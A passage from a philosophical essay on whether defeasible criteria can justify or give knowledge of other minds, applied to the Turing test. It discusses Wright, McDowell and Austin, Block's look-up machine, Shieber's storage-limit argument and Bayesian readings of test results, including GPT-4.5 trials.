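Taken literally, though, the reading implies that every justified ascription is true, because it requires a justified ascription to be entailed by truths, and anything truths entail is itself true. A passer-by who calls an ambulance for an actor convincingly pretending to be in pain would then have had no justification for thinking he was hurt. But a criterion that admits exceptions was supposed to explain how she could be justified and wrong. It would be better to say that the criterion justifies her judgement, and that the complete facts, if they entail anything about the man's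 pain, make the judgement true or false. Functionalists and their critics dispute whether the facts do entail anything about his pain, and the existence of criteria does not settle that dispute.

#### The catch-all clause

Another way to close the list is to add a general clause, such as "and nothing else is wrong". Wright gives a reason to distrust this. Jones is sitting miserably in a dentist's waiting room, looking and behaving like someone with toothache. Normally we could reasonably believe that he has toothache. But suppose that many people have been faking toothache lately, say to get out of compulsory games. There may have been just enough faking to make us hesitate about Jones, without giving us a reason to think that he is faking too.

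The clause must therefore rule out strange facts about Jones and also any information that would make it sensible to keep an open mind about whether the judgement will last. Wright tries requiring that the speaker have no reason to expect that later information will force him to withdraw the judgement, or even to keep an open mind about whether it will.

That requirement is too strong. Someone who meets it has reason to believe that no such news will come. If he also expects to go on learning for a long time, he has reason to expect that what he learns will continue to support the judgement that Jones has toothache. But then it is reasonable for him to accept that judgement now, whatever Jones is doing. The formula would still be true if we replaced Jones's behaviour with the price of fish, so everything would count as a criterion of everything else.

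Wright leaves open whether a better wording is possible. But a similar problem may arise for anyone who says that a machine must think if it converses sensibly and nothing about it is abnormal. Unless they can say what counts as abnormal without relying on whether the machine thinks, the condition that nothing is abnormal may entail that the machine thinks even without the sensible conversation.

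### Why some grounds should come from meaning

In "Criteria: A New Foundation for Semantics" (1974), Gordon Baker tried to build a theory of meaning on criteria. On the traditional theory, to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. Baker proposed that criteria, rather than truth conditions, fix a statement's meaning. This fits how people show they understand a word like "pain". They apply it when they see the right behaviour and take it back when they learn about the rehearsal. Baker returned to the subject in "Defeasibility and Meaning" (1977), published in a volume in honour of Hart.

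The theory cannot cover every statement, at least if criteria are themselves statements, as Baker took them to be. If understanding any statement required first understanding another, a learner could never start. *Anti-realist Semantics* concludes that some statements must get their meaning in another way.

Wright's main argument that some grounds must come from meaning is also about a series that cannot start. Applied to pain, it goes like this:

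1. Suppose that every ground for saying that someone else is in pain is a symptom.
2. Then we need evidence from experience that groaning is a reason to say it.
3. To get that evidence, we must check whether groaning goes with something else that we already accept as a reason, such as wincing.
4. But wincing is a symptom too, so we need evidence that it is a reason, and we can get this only by using some further ground.
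5. We cannot go on like this for ever, so we could never establish that anything is a reason to say that someone is in pain.
6. Since we do have such reasons, at least one of them does not depend on evidence of this kind.

Beran argues that we cannot check a test for thought the way we can check a test for a disease that has no symptoms yet. Doctors can wait to see who falls ill, but we are still looking for a reliable test for thought and have no independent test to check it against.

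Someone who holds the traditional theory can reject the argument at the start by saying that he knows what would make it true that another man is in pain, whether or not he has any way of telling. But he then has to explain how experience could teach him that groaning is a sign of something he never experiences in other people. If he answers that groaning is a sign by convention, he has accepted criteria, and it is unclear what his knowledge of the truth condition adds to his use of the word "pain".

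### The objection that thought is an explanatory hypothesis

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor deny that every ground must be either a criterion or a symptom. In *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), they accuse Wittgenstein of a kind of logical behaviourism that rests on an operationalist view of language, according to which a term's meaning lies in the procedures we use to decide whether to apply it.

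Chihara and Fodor offer an example from physics. When physicists see a track of droplets in a cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour, they conclude that a charged particle has passed through it. They believe in the particles because a theory that includes them explains the tracks. They did not learn the connection by observing particles and tracks together, and it is not part of the meaning of "particle" that particles leave tracks. Chihara and Fodor think that we ascribe pain and thought to people on the same basis, because these states explain what people do. A child may learn mental words by learning how a large number of states are connected with one another, with what happens to people and with their behaviour, and need not attach each word to a sign.

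Chihara and Fodor also argue from the case of dreams. If the criterion of having dreamed is what someone says when he wakes up, then scientists who start to detect dreams from brain activity and eye movements have apparently given "dream" a new meaning. They find it much more natural to say that the scientists have learned something about dreams.

Their view explains exceptions well. If the woman opens her correspondent's case and finds a list of stored replies, the list explains the letters better than thought does, so she loses her reason for ascribing thought. She doesn't need a rule of language to see this.

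A defender of criteria can accept much of it. In Wright's formula, P no longer supports Q for someone who has information that would explain P without Q, so explanations already matter. The two sides still disagree about what justifies the woman before she opens the case. According to Chihara and Fodor, she is justified only if thought explains the letters well compared with other explanations. On the criterial view, the letters justify her unless she has information that supports another explanation. The criterial view seems closer to what people do, since few of us compare hypotheses before we decide that a friend is thinking about what we said. But Chihara and Fodor can answer that a belief may rest on a good explanation even if the believer has never worked it out.

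In *Anti-realist Semantics*, Wright replies that critics of criteria tend to attack a stronger claim than his, namely that everyone who understands a word must know that experience could never bear on whether its criteria are good grounds. He claims only that someone can understand the word without any idea how experience could bear on this, though people may acquire such an idea later. In the time of the alchemists, someone could understand "gold" without knowing how to investigate whether the accepted signs of gold were good ones. Today, understanding the word requires more. Wright agrees that the concept has changed, but he treats whether chemists are still studying the same thing as a separate question. A defender of criteria could say the same about dreams.

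Another reply is that a hypothesis must mean something before it can explain anything. To ask whether pain explains someone's groaning, we must already know what "pain" stands for, and perhaps we can know this only through criteria. Chihara and Fodor have a good answer. A theory can define all its terms together, as David Lewis later tried to do for mental terms. But the theory would have to include principles such as "people in pain often groan". Someone could reject one of these principles, but not all of them, and still understand the word "pain". So even on this account, the meaning of "pain" includes some connection with behaviour, though not a separate rule for each sign.

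Wright later concluded that defenders of criteria had claimed too much. If faking could become common enough to make toothache behaviour an unreliable ground, then that behaviour is not necessarily good evidence of toothache. Wright answers the objection that faking makes sense only where most such behaviour is genuine. He argues that a ground fails if we often find ourselves unable to rely on it, even if nobody shows that the judgement is false, and that nothing in the meaning of "toothache" limits how often that can happen.

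He suggests that a weaker notion of a criterion may survive. A criterion in this sense helps to fix what a word means, and we can use it without first having evidence from experience, but experience could still discredit it. If conversation is a criterion of thought only in this weaker sense, people were right to rely on it without first testing it. They might have to stop if they often met things that conversed well but gave them some other reason to withdraw the judgement that those things think.

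## Whether a defeasible criterion can give knowledge

A person can be justified in a judgement without knowing that it is true, and most defenders of criteria wanted them to provide both justification and knowledge. In his 1982 British Academy lecture "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge", John McDowell argued that criteria cannot give knowledge if new information can always defeat them.

### McDowell's objection

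Imagine two men in two waiting rooms, each holding his jaw and wincing. One has toothache. The other is pretending, and does it perfectly. Clara watches the man with toothache, Hugh watches the pretender, and each concludes that the man is in pain. Applied to them, McDowell's argument runs as follows:

1. If the criteria for toothache admit exceptions, both men satisfy them.
2. Clara and Hugh experience only the behaviour that satisfies the criteria. The toothache itself is beyond the reach of their experience.
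3. So Clara's experience gives her nothing that Hugh's does not give him.
4. What Hugh has is compatible with there being no toothache, because his man has none. So what Clara has is compatible with that too.
5. If, for all Clara knows, her man may have no toothache, she does not know that he has.

Clara is right and Hugh is wrong, but neither has access to the fact that makes her right. McDowell asks how a fact that neither can access could give Clara knowledge that Hugh lacks. A defender of criteria cannot answer that Clara has learned from experience how often wincing goes with toothache, because that would make wincing a symptom of toothache rather than a criterion for it.

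In Wright's shorter version, someone who claims to know something claims to have a conclusive basis for it, which stays conclusive whatever else she learns. Since a defeasible criterion can lose its force when she learns more, recognising that a man satisfies the criteria for pain cannot amount to knowing that he is in pain.

### McDowell's alternative

McDowell rejects the first step. On his account, the pretender only makes it look as if he satisfies the criteria for toothache, while Clara perceives the other man's state itself. Wikforss reports in *Direct Knowledge and Other Minds* that, for sensations such as pain, McDowell prefers to say that Clara perceives the man expressing his pain, which he can do only if he is in pain.

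This view is a form of disjunctivism. When a man appears to be in pain, either this is a mere appearance or the fact that he is in pain is itself manifest. McDowell denies that Clara and Hugh both experience some third thing, the behaviour, and then draw the same conclusion from it.

Criteria understood this way are indefeasible, though people can still be wrong about whether someone satisfies them. If a mark in the snow is a fox's footprint, then a fox has been there, and no later discovery can change that. But a boy with a carved stamp can make a mark that looks the same, and a walker may mistake it for a fox's footprint. Whether the walker sees a footprint or a fake depends partly on luck. McDowell accepts this, saying that seeing how things are always involves some "kindness from the world" (quoted in Graham and Pedersen, *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons,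 and epistemological disjunctivism*).

Commentators usually take McDowell's disjunctivism to be about what entitles us to our beliefs, and distinguish it from similar views about the nature of perception. Gomes (2011), in *McDowell's disjunctivism and other minds*, questions that reading and points out that McDowell first proposed the view to deal with a problem about other minds.

### Wright's search for a defence

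Wright constructs a reply for defenders of defeasible criteria. They can say that seeing a man satisfy the criteria for pain entitles Clara to claim to know that he is in pain, though her knowing does not consist in seeing this. If she finds out that he was pretending, she has to withdraw the claim. A sceptic who says she was never entitled to make it is only objecting to a convention about how we use the word "know".

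Wright then asks what Clara's knowledge does consist in. If it consists in facts she could find out, it is unclear why she should settle for criteria. Besides, evidence that a man was pretending can always turn up later. If the facts are out of her reach, the sceptic can ask why it is reasonable to treat the criteria as a sign of them. A village might agree to treat early snowdrops as grounds for predicting a dry March, but the practice would be hard to distinguish from a superstition.

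Another way out is to redefine knowledge, so that "I know that he is in pain" means only that the speaker has seen him satisfy the criteria and has come across nothing that defeats them. Hugh would then know that the pretender was in pain, until he discovered the pretence. Wright points out that Hugh could then say "I used to know that, but I don't any more", though he had forgotten nothing. The proposal also concedes the sceptic's claim that we lack knowledge of the ordinary kind, which guarantees truth.

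A defender may refuse to say what knowledge consists in, and explain the word "know" entirely by the conditions for making and withdrawing claims to it. Wright thinks that the sceptic still has an objection. Nobody can responsibly assert something while expecting to have to take it back, though a chess player may sensibly advance a bishop while expecting to have to retreat it. When Clara says that the man is in pain, she is telling other people something they can act on, so she needs a reason to think that later information will not overturn it. The sceptic, who first asked how she infers the man's pain from his behaviour, now asks how she can infer from her present information what later information will show, and a convention about the word "pain" does not answer that question.

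Wright adds that losing knowledge would not be too disturbing if we could keep reasonable belief, but this last doubt threatens reasonable belief too. It also applies to anything we assert without conclusive proof, so it gives no special reason to distrust judgements about minds.

### Austin on special reasons for doubt

In *Other Minds* (1946), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin asks what a speaker has to rule out before he can say that he knows. A man says that there is a goldfinch in the garden and, when someone asks how he knows, replies "From its red head." A critic may object that woodpeckers have red heads too. This is a specific objection, and the man has to deal with it. But if the critic can't say what is missing, Austin thinks it is silly for him to keep repeating that the red head isn't enough. He writes, "Enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything." The man must be able to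 show that, for present purposes, the bird can't be anything else, but ordinarily he doesn't have to show that it isn't stuffed.

If someone has a reason to suspect that a bird is stuffed, there are recognised ways to check. Austin objects to doubts raised without such a reason. He thinks philosophers play a conjurer's trick when they ask whether something is a real table without saying how it might be fake. The conjurer asks a member of the audience to satisfy himself that a hat is ordinary, and the man agrees uneasily, not knowing what to look for.

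Sayward, in *Applying the Concept of Pain*, reaches a similar conclusion about pretence. In ordinary cases where it is reasonable to suspect that someone is pretending to be in pain, something about the case makes the suspicion reasonable. To know that he is in pain, we have to rule that out or show that it doesn't count against his being in pain.

A defender of criteria can use this to answer McDowell's last two steps. Clara's experience may be compatible with the man's having no toothache, but it doesn't follow that, for all she knows, he has none. If nothing suggests that he is pretending, she may know that he isn't.

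Austin would also dispute some of what Wright says about the future. Suppose that we have made sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. According to Austin, we wouldn't know what to say, but we wouldn't say that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. He concludes that calling it a real goldfinch was not a prediction. This seems right about the goldfinch, but when we discover that a man was faking toothache, we do say that we were wrong. So Wright's point still holds for judgements about pain.

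Austin's condition also seems too weak to be a full account of knowledge. In *Enough is Enough*, Longworth (2016) cites Thompson Clarke's example of plane spotters whose manual leaves out one type of plane because it is so rare. From the ground, that plane looks exactly like a certain bomber. A spotter who has never heard of the rare type checks every feature in the manual and reports a bomber. He may well be right, and nobody could blame him, but he doesn't seem to know that it is a bomber, because there is a reason to suspect an error even though he is unaware of it.

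Longworth therefore reads Austin as giving only a necessary condition for knowledge. On this reading, a knower must be able to answer any specific doubt that someone has reason to raise, but she must also have something equivalent to proof, a position she could not be in if she were wrong. Longworth models this reading on McDowell's later work, in which seeing that something is so guarantees that it is so, and a knower must also respond sensibly to independent evidence for and against it. If Longworth is right, Austin gives less support to defeasible criteria than he first appears to.

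### Criticisms of McDowell

Wikforss agrees with McDowell that a connection of meaning that admits exceptions is suspect. She thinks that connections of meaning hold between descriptions. "Sunburn" implies that the sun caused the redness and "red skin" does not, although both may describe the same shoulder. In the same way, "pain behaviour" is connected with pain by its meaning, and "grimacing" is not. On her view, no description has a connection of meaning with pain that holds only most of the time. Her argument is perhaps too quick, since defenders of criteria claim that "grimacing" is related to "pain" in just the way she rules out, and she does not refute their examples one by one.

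She does not accept that we perceive other people's mental states, though. When a woman pours a glass of water and drinks it, we see her drink and infer that she is thirsty. If we disagree about whether she was thirsty, we can usually still agree on what she did. Wikforss thinks something similar is true of language. When a remark makes no sense, we are readier to decide that the speaker made a slip or used a word oddly than to change our minds about which sentence she uttered.

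McDowell fears that if Clara and Hugh experience the same thing, they experience only the movement of a face and limbs, with the mind hidden behind them. Wikforss replies that they could both see a man acting as if he were in pain. This is less than seeing that he is in pain, but much more than seeing his jaw move, because only something with a mind can act. Hugh misunderstood what the pretender was doing, but he was not under an illusion.

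In *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, Dennis (2014) finds an inconsistency in McDowell's reply to scepticism. The sceptic argues that a genuine experience and a deceptive one can be indistinguishable, and infers that the genuine one supports our beliefs no better than the deceptive one. McDowell wants to accept the premise but block the inference. But if Clara's experience guarantees that the man is in pain, and she can tell by reflection that it does, then she can tell that she is not in Hugh's position, so the two experiences are distinguishable. Dennis concludes that McDowell must either reject the sceptic's premise or give up the claim that perception can support a belief indefeasibly. McDowell might answer that we are fallible at telling which kind of experience we are having, but Dennis thinks this answer rests on a mistaken idea of fallibility.

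Longworth draws a distinction that may help McDowell. A sober man can know that he isn't severely drunk, even though a severely drunk man may be unable to know that he isn't sober. Perhaps Clara can likewise know that she isn't deceived, even though Hugh can't know that he is. The comparison is imperfect, because drink has damaged the drunk man's judgement and nothing is wrong with Hugh's.

Many readers think McDowell bases his disjunctivism on the claim that a knower's reasons must be available to her on reflection. Gersel, in *McDowell's Overlooked Argument for Disjunctivism*, instead derives it from McDowell's realism and his early debate with Michael Dummett. That would give disjunctivism independent support, but it would not by itself remove the conflict that Dennis describes.

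### Two machines that write the same letters

Suppose Ruth and Joan have each had twenty years of sensible letters from a machine, and the two sets of letters match word for word. Ruth's machine thinks, but Joan's is a look-up machine and, if Block is right, does not think. Both women know that their correspondents are machines, but neither has looked inside. For now we can assume that being a machine is not in itself a reason to doubt that it thinks.

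| Account | Ruth, whose machine thinks | Joan, whose machine looks up its replies |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible criteria | She may claim to know that it thinks, and she does know, provided that nothing in fact defeats the criteria. | She may claim to know that it thinks, but she is wrong. |
| Knowledge redefined as having criteria and no known defeater | She knows that it thinks. | She "knows" that it thinks until she finds the list. |
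| Austin, on Longworth's reading | She can answer every doubt that anyone has reason to raise. She knows if she also has something equivalent to proof. | She can answer the same doubts, but she does not know. |
| McDowell | The letters express thoughts, and she knows this by reading them. | The letters only appear to express thoughts, so she does not know. |

The choice between these accounts does not change the verdict on either machine, because every account takes it as given whether the machine thinks. It hardly changes the verdict on the women either, since every account except the redefinition, which has little to recommend it, allows that Ruth may know and denies that Joan does. No account helps the women find out which of them is in Ruth's position, because the only evidence Ruth can offer is the letters, and Joan can offer the same letters.

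The accounts also agree that misleading evidence can undermine a claim to know. Suppose an engineer falsely tells Ruth that her machine works from a list. If criteria are defeasible, his report removes her justification, and she no longer knows. On McDowell's account, her letters still express thoughts, but she can't ignore the engineer and go on claiming to know, because McDowell requires a knower to respond to independent evidence. Indefeasible support rules out error while she has it, but she can still lose it.

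McDowell's account doesn't revive the entailment reading of Turing's test, even though a machine that satisfies his criteria must think. His criterion is that the letters express thoughts, and nobody can say that without using mental vocabulary. If we describe the letters only as strings of words, they don't guarantee thought, because both machines produce the same strings and Joan's doesn't think. An engineer could not use McDowell's criterion to find out whether a machine thinks, because he would have to decide that before he could say the machine met it.

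Wikforss's reply is harder to apply to machines. She could say that Clara and Hugh both see a man acting as if he were in pain, because even a pretender has a mind. But if Joan's machine has no mind, it isn't acting at all, so it isn't acting as if it thinks. We can safely say only that the machines have the printed words in common, and McDowell said that this kind of neutral evidence would fall short of knowledge. Wikforss herself treats mistaking a robot for a human being as a special case, the one error about other minds that may really be like an illusion.

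If Ruth knows that her machine thinks and that look-up machines do not, she can apparently infer that hers is not a look-up machine without ever opening it. On Mark Kaplan's reading of Austin, which Longworth rejects, someone can know that a bird is a goldfinch, and that no goldfinch is stuffed, without being in a position to know that this bird isn't stuffed. Longworth answers that anyone who has proof that the bird is a goldfinch and that no goldfinch is stuffed also has proof that this bird isn't stuffed. That is hard to deny, but it is also hard to believe that Ruth can find out how her machine works by rereading the letters. Someone who thinks she can't has a reason to say that she never knew that it thinks, and that the letters gave her only a justified belief that happened to be true.

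## Physical limits and probable evidence

Joan's look-up machine writes the same letters as Ruth's machine, but nobody could build it because its list would not fit in the universe. Some defenders of Turing's test conclude that passing a hard enough conversational test is nomically sufficient for thought, meaning that the laws of nature guarantee that whatever passes it thinks. Others claim only that a pass makes thought more probable. Both views are compatible with Block's claim that there is no contradiction in a machine passing without thinking.

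### The size of the list

If a judge can choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, a look-up machine needs a thousand stored replies for the first exchange. The judge can follow each reply with any of a thousand further remarks, so the machine needs a million replies for the second exchange and a billion for the third. In general, with *b* possible remarks per turn, the *n*th exchange needs *b<sup>n</sup>* replies. Fifty exchanges would take about 10<sup>150</sup> replies, and a machine with a thousand times as much storage could handle only one more exchange.

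A real judge has far more than a thousand remarks to choose from. In the 2013 draft of his paper, McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, which allows about 7.3 × 10<sup>988</sup> different strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 85 words, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common, with some room for punctuation and invented words such as names. He estimates, very crudely, that this leaves 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks per turn. He slightly miscalculates the total for fifty exchanges, giving 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes when his own figures imply about 10<sup>18,376</sup>. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the published paper's total as about 10<sup>22,278</sup>, which works out to between 10<sup>445</sup> and 10<sup>446</sup> remarks per turn.

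Most of the remarks that McDermott counts are still nonsense, such as "cupboard the of seven". The list has to include them, because a judge may type nonsense to see what happens, but it would be enormous even without them. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word. On that estimate, a judge who always wrote exactly ten words of ordinary English would have about 2<sup>50</sup> remarks to choose from at each turn, and fifty exchanges would need more than 10<sup>752</sup> replies. McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is roughly the smallest distance that has any meaning in current physics.

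### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turns these limits into an argument for the test. He concedes Block's point about meaning, but thinks that if a machine passed, denying its intelligence would be mere stubbornness. A boy can fake a cold because a cold has a hidden cause as well as symptoms, but it would be silly to say that a man who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian is only faking fluency. Shieber asks how much of Block's objection remains if we require very slightly less than logical proof.

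He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a man claims that two huge networks of dots and lines have different patterns of connection, and a woman has no time to check. She secretly picks one network, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks him which one it was. He can tell if the patterns differ, but if they are the same, the new drawing fits both networks equally well and he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The woman never gets a proof in the ordinary sense, but by repeating the test she can make the chance of error as small as she likes.

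Applied to conversation, the argument goes as follows:

1. A judge takes a random sample from all the series of remarks that anyone could make, and tries them on the machine.
2. If the machine responds sensibly to at least three-quarters of a large sample, it almost certainly could respond sensibly to more than half of all such series.
3. A machine that relied on memorised replies would need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation in order to do this.
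4. The universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits.
5. That is too little for conversations of more than about 140 words.
6. So a machine that passes many tests of at least a minute each is not relying on memorised replies.

The second step depends on a formula. If a machine can handle no more than half of all the series, the chance that it will handle over three-quarters of a random sample of *k* series is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred series and less than 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand. It applies to the chance that a machine without the general ability does well. The chance that a machine that has done well lacks the ability also depends on how common machines without it are, though this hardly matters with a large enough sample.

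Real judges ask about things like the weather and people's childhoods rather than choosing remarks at random from everything anyone could type, and a programmer can prepare for such questions. But judges can also follow up a weak answer, and Shieber points out that this can expose a machine much faster than random questions would.

Shieber sets a generous bound on storage. He allows one bit for every cubic Planck length in the accessible universe, about 10<sup>184</sup> bits, and rounds this up to 10<sup>200</sup>. The holographic principle, according to which the information in a region depends on its surface area and not its volume, would lower the figure to about 10<sup>120</sup>. He then calculates that the possible variations of a conversation outnumber 10<sup>200</sup> bits once it contains roughly 670 bits of English, the base-2 logarithm of 10<sup>200</sup>. That is about 140 words,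 which take less than a minute to say. If he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand powers of ten, he would still need only about 800 words.

Later calculations in a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) tighten the limit. A memorising machine with the whole universe for storage could last about 37 seconds in a Turing Test. If the universe were ten times as old, and so had more room, the machine would gain about half a second. But most of the universe's storage would be too far away for replies to arrive in time, and allowing for the speed of light lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

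Block suggested that his machine might exist somewhere in our universe if matter there were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the holographic limit applies however finely matter divides. This is a good reason to doubt that such a machine exists in our universe, but it doesn't defend the entailment reading against Block, because his counterexample works just as well in a world with different physics.

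### Unthinking machines that are not lists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that conversation is nomically sufficient for thought and points to a serious gap in it. Even if the laws of nature rule out a look-up machine, they may allow something else that converses well without thinking.

A physical argument can easily rule out too little, as the encyclopedia's does. It quotes Frank Tipler's calculation about a man who tries to run a conversational program by hand. Tipler supposes that a human brain holds about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which would fill more than a hundred million books, and that the man has to consult all of them within a hundred seconds. Moving the books that fast would take the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants, so nobody could do what the man in Searle's Chinese room does at anything like normal conversational speed. But the calculation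 doesn't exclude an electronic computer that runs the same program, because the computer doesn't have to move books. It also doesn't apply to Block's list, whose problem is that it is too large to store in any number of libraries.

A machine might also combine a much smaller list of stored conversations with tricks like those Weizenbaum used. Block suggested such a hybrid and thought that it might pass the test within the laws of nature. McDermott gives an example of such a trick, in which a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A full list needs a separate set of conversations for every name the judge might have given, but a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one set. McDermott says that nobody has a realistic proposal for shrinking the list far enough without serious research into language and reasoning, and he suspects that a program with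 enough of these "tricks" would just be an ordinary intelligent program. He may be right, but Shieber's calculation can't show it, because it applies only to machines that memorise their replies.

Language models are a more pressing example. They don't store a reply to every conversation, so the storage limit doesn't rule them out. People disagree about whether they think. The encyclopedia quotes David Chalmers's remark that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggests "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". If there is a mindless path to good conversation, then a machine can pass without thinking and without breaking any law of nature.

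Robert French's work suggests that harder questions could close the gap. He argued in 1990 that nothing could pass a full Turing test unless it had the low-level associations that people pick up from living as people do. A judge could ask, for example, whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, or whether a pen is better as a weapon than a grand piano is as a wheelbarrow. French was objecting that the test is too hard, but if only something with a humanlike mind could answer such questions convincingly, passing would be excellent evidence of thought. The encyclopedia gives two reasons to doubt this. People disagree about the answers, and a machine that learns might acquire the same associations that a child does. If it could acquire them just by finding patterns in what people have written, passing would leave open whether finding patterns is enough for thought.

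We can use physics to work out which machines could exist, but not which of them think. To show that conversing well is nomically sufficient for thought, someone would have to show that every physically possible way of doing it involves thinking. They could hardly do this without an account of what thinking is, and the disputes about internal structure suggest that nobody has one their opponents would accept. Shieber acknowledges that his argument defeats only Block's objection, and that some other objection to the test may succeed.

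### Passing as evidence

The probabilistic reading doesn't need any such survey. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that a Turing test is a source of good inductive evidence, and in 2001 he stressed that new evidence can outweigh it. Shieber explains that the evidence must support two inferences. A judge who has heard many sensible replies can infer, by ordinary induction from a sample, that the machine would reply sensibly to other remarks. To conclude that the machine thinks, he also has to infer that thinking is the best explanation of its success.

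In a 1978 reply to Moor, Stalker claimed that a computational procedure explains the machine's success better than thought does. Moor answered that thought explains it at least as well. The two explanations don't obviously compete, since perhaps a machine can think by following a procedure, just as a man can walk home by putting one foot in front of the other. Shieber doubts that anyone could compare "it thinks" with "it looks up its replies in a table" without begging the question, but his own calculation seems to make the table a bad explanation, because it would need more storage than the universe contains.

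Some invented figures show how this kind of evidence works. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a machine thinks, before she tests it. She believes that thinking machines pass the test 90 per cent of the time and that unthinking ones pass 5 per cent of the time. Out of a thousand such machines, 200 think, and 180 of those pass. The other 800 don't think, and 40 of those pass. So 180 of the 220 machines that pass are thinkers, and if hers passes she should be about 82 per cent confident that it thinks. Writing T for "it thinks" and S for "it passes", the calculation is:

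P(T | S) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose she learns that the questions had leaked, and that with a leak unthinking machines would also pass 90 per cent of the time. Then 720 of the 800 unthinking machines pass, along with the 180 thinkers, and her confidence returns to 180 in 900, or the 20 per cent she started with. Provided that leaks are equally likely whether or not the machine thinks, the news removes the support the test had given without giving her any reason to believe that this machine doesn't think. This makes the news an undercutting defeater, whereas a rebutting defeater would lower her confidence below 20 per cent. Undercutting can also be partial. If only a few questions had leaked, and unthinking machines would pass 45 per cent of the time, her confidence would be about 33 per cent.

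Because questions can leak, it also matters who asks them. Shieber notes that an interactive proof convinces only the person who conducts it, because nobody else can be sure that the questions were unpredictable. Researchers on language software call this problem the "cooked demo", in which the demonstrator sticks to topics that the program handles well. So the woman who wrote letters for twenty years has better evidence than a friend who reads the whole correspondence afterwards, because the friend has to take her word that she didn't send her letters to the engineers in advance.

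### Luck and reliable tricks

Selmer Bringsjord objected in 1994 that an unthinking machine might pass by luck, even in a fairly long test with fairly expert judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing had repeated tests in mind, and that enough of them make the chance of a lucky success as small as one likes. On the invented figures, an unthinking machine with a 5 per cent chance of passing each test would pass three independent tests only once in 8,000 attempts. After three passes, the woman should be more than 99.9 per cent confident that her machine thinks.

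This works only if the tests are independent, so that an unthinking machine that has passed once is no more likely than before to pass again. The 5 per cent might instead arise because one unthinking machine in twenty uses a trick that always works, while the rest always fail. In that case, 5 per cent of unthinking machines would still pass a single test, but repeating the test would hardly help.

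| How unthinking machines pass | Confidence after one pass | Confidence after at least 75 passes in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| By luck, with a 5 per cent chance in each test | 82 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| By a trick that one in twenty of them has and that always works | 82 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Because the questions leaked, which gives all of them a 90 per cent chance in each test | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

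In the second case, nearly all the 200 thinkers reach 75 passes, and so do the 40 machines with the trick. A thousand more tests of the same kind would not separate the two groups. Shieber's formula has the same limitation. It shows that a machine that relies on luck will almost never do well on a large sample, but a machine with a reliable trick doesn't rely on luck. It has a general ability to converse, and the question is whether it needs to think to use that ability.

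A judge has to change the test to find a trick. She can make it longer, bring in more expert questioners or choose subjects that the builders probably didn't expect. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that beats skilled opponents in many long games, then loses a series of short ones because the new players have found a strategy that exposes it every time. Its earlier successes are then weaker evidence that it thinks.

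### Results from actual tests

Early contests show that tricks can fool inexpert judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. The encyclopedia says these trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do. McDermott is harsher about the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which interviews usually lasted five minutes and the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Contestants advised one another to invent a zany character, get the judges talking about themselves and use up the time with long prepared speeches. Hardly anyone would say these programs thought, so the pass rate for unthinking machines in a short, gentle test is probably well above the invented 5 per cent.

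Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, was closer to Turing's game. If they had been unable to tell the machine from the human, they would have chosen the machine about half the time. They apparently noticed a difference but mistook the machine's manner for a human's.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unthinking machine would do as well, which the experiment can't measure. Someone who thinks such a machine would rarely win should become much more confident that GPT-4.5 thinks, but someone who expects any program trained on enough human writing to sound human, whether or not it thinks, has little reason to change their mind. The five-minute limit is far longer than Shieber needs to exclude memorised replies, but it gives a judge little time to discover a subtler trick.

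Later tests add only limited evidence. The judges in the Finnish experiment did about as well as they would have by guessing, but they reached a verdict in only 33 games, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Passing the stricter test that Temtsin and colleagues ran would have been better evidence of thought than passing an easier one, but the model's failure isn't strong evidence that it doesn't think. The invented figures were based on the assumption that thinking machines nearly always pass, but such machines would often fail if many of them thought in ways that gave them away, as Turing allowed.

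### Where the link gets its authority

Nobody has measured how often thinking and unthinking machines pass the test. That would require first sorting machines into thinkers and non-thinkers, and as Beran pointed out, we have no independent test for doing so. Wright starts his regress argument from the same difficulty and concludes that some grounds must come from meaning.

A defender of the probabilistic reading may treat thought as an explanatory hypothesis, as Chihara and Fodor do. He could then use a theory of thought to estimate how likely a thinker is to converse well, without needing a sample already sorted into thinkers and non-thinkers. But his estimates would be only as reliable as the theory. People who disagree about whether a language model's workings amount to thought will also disagree about how often unthinking machines converse well.

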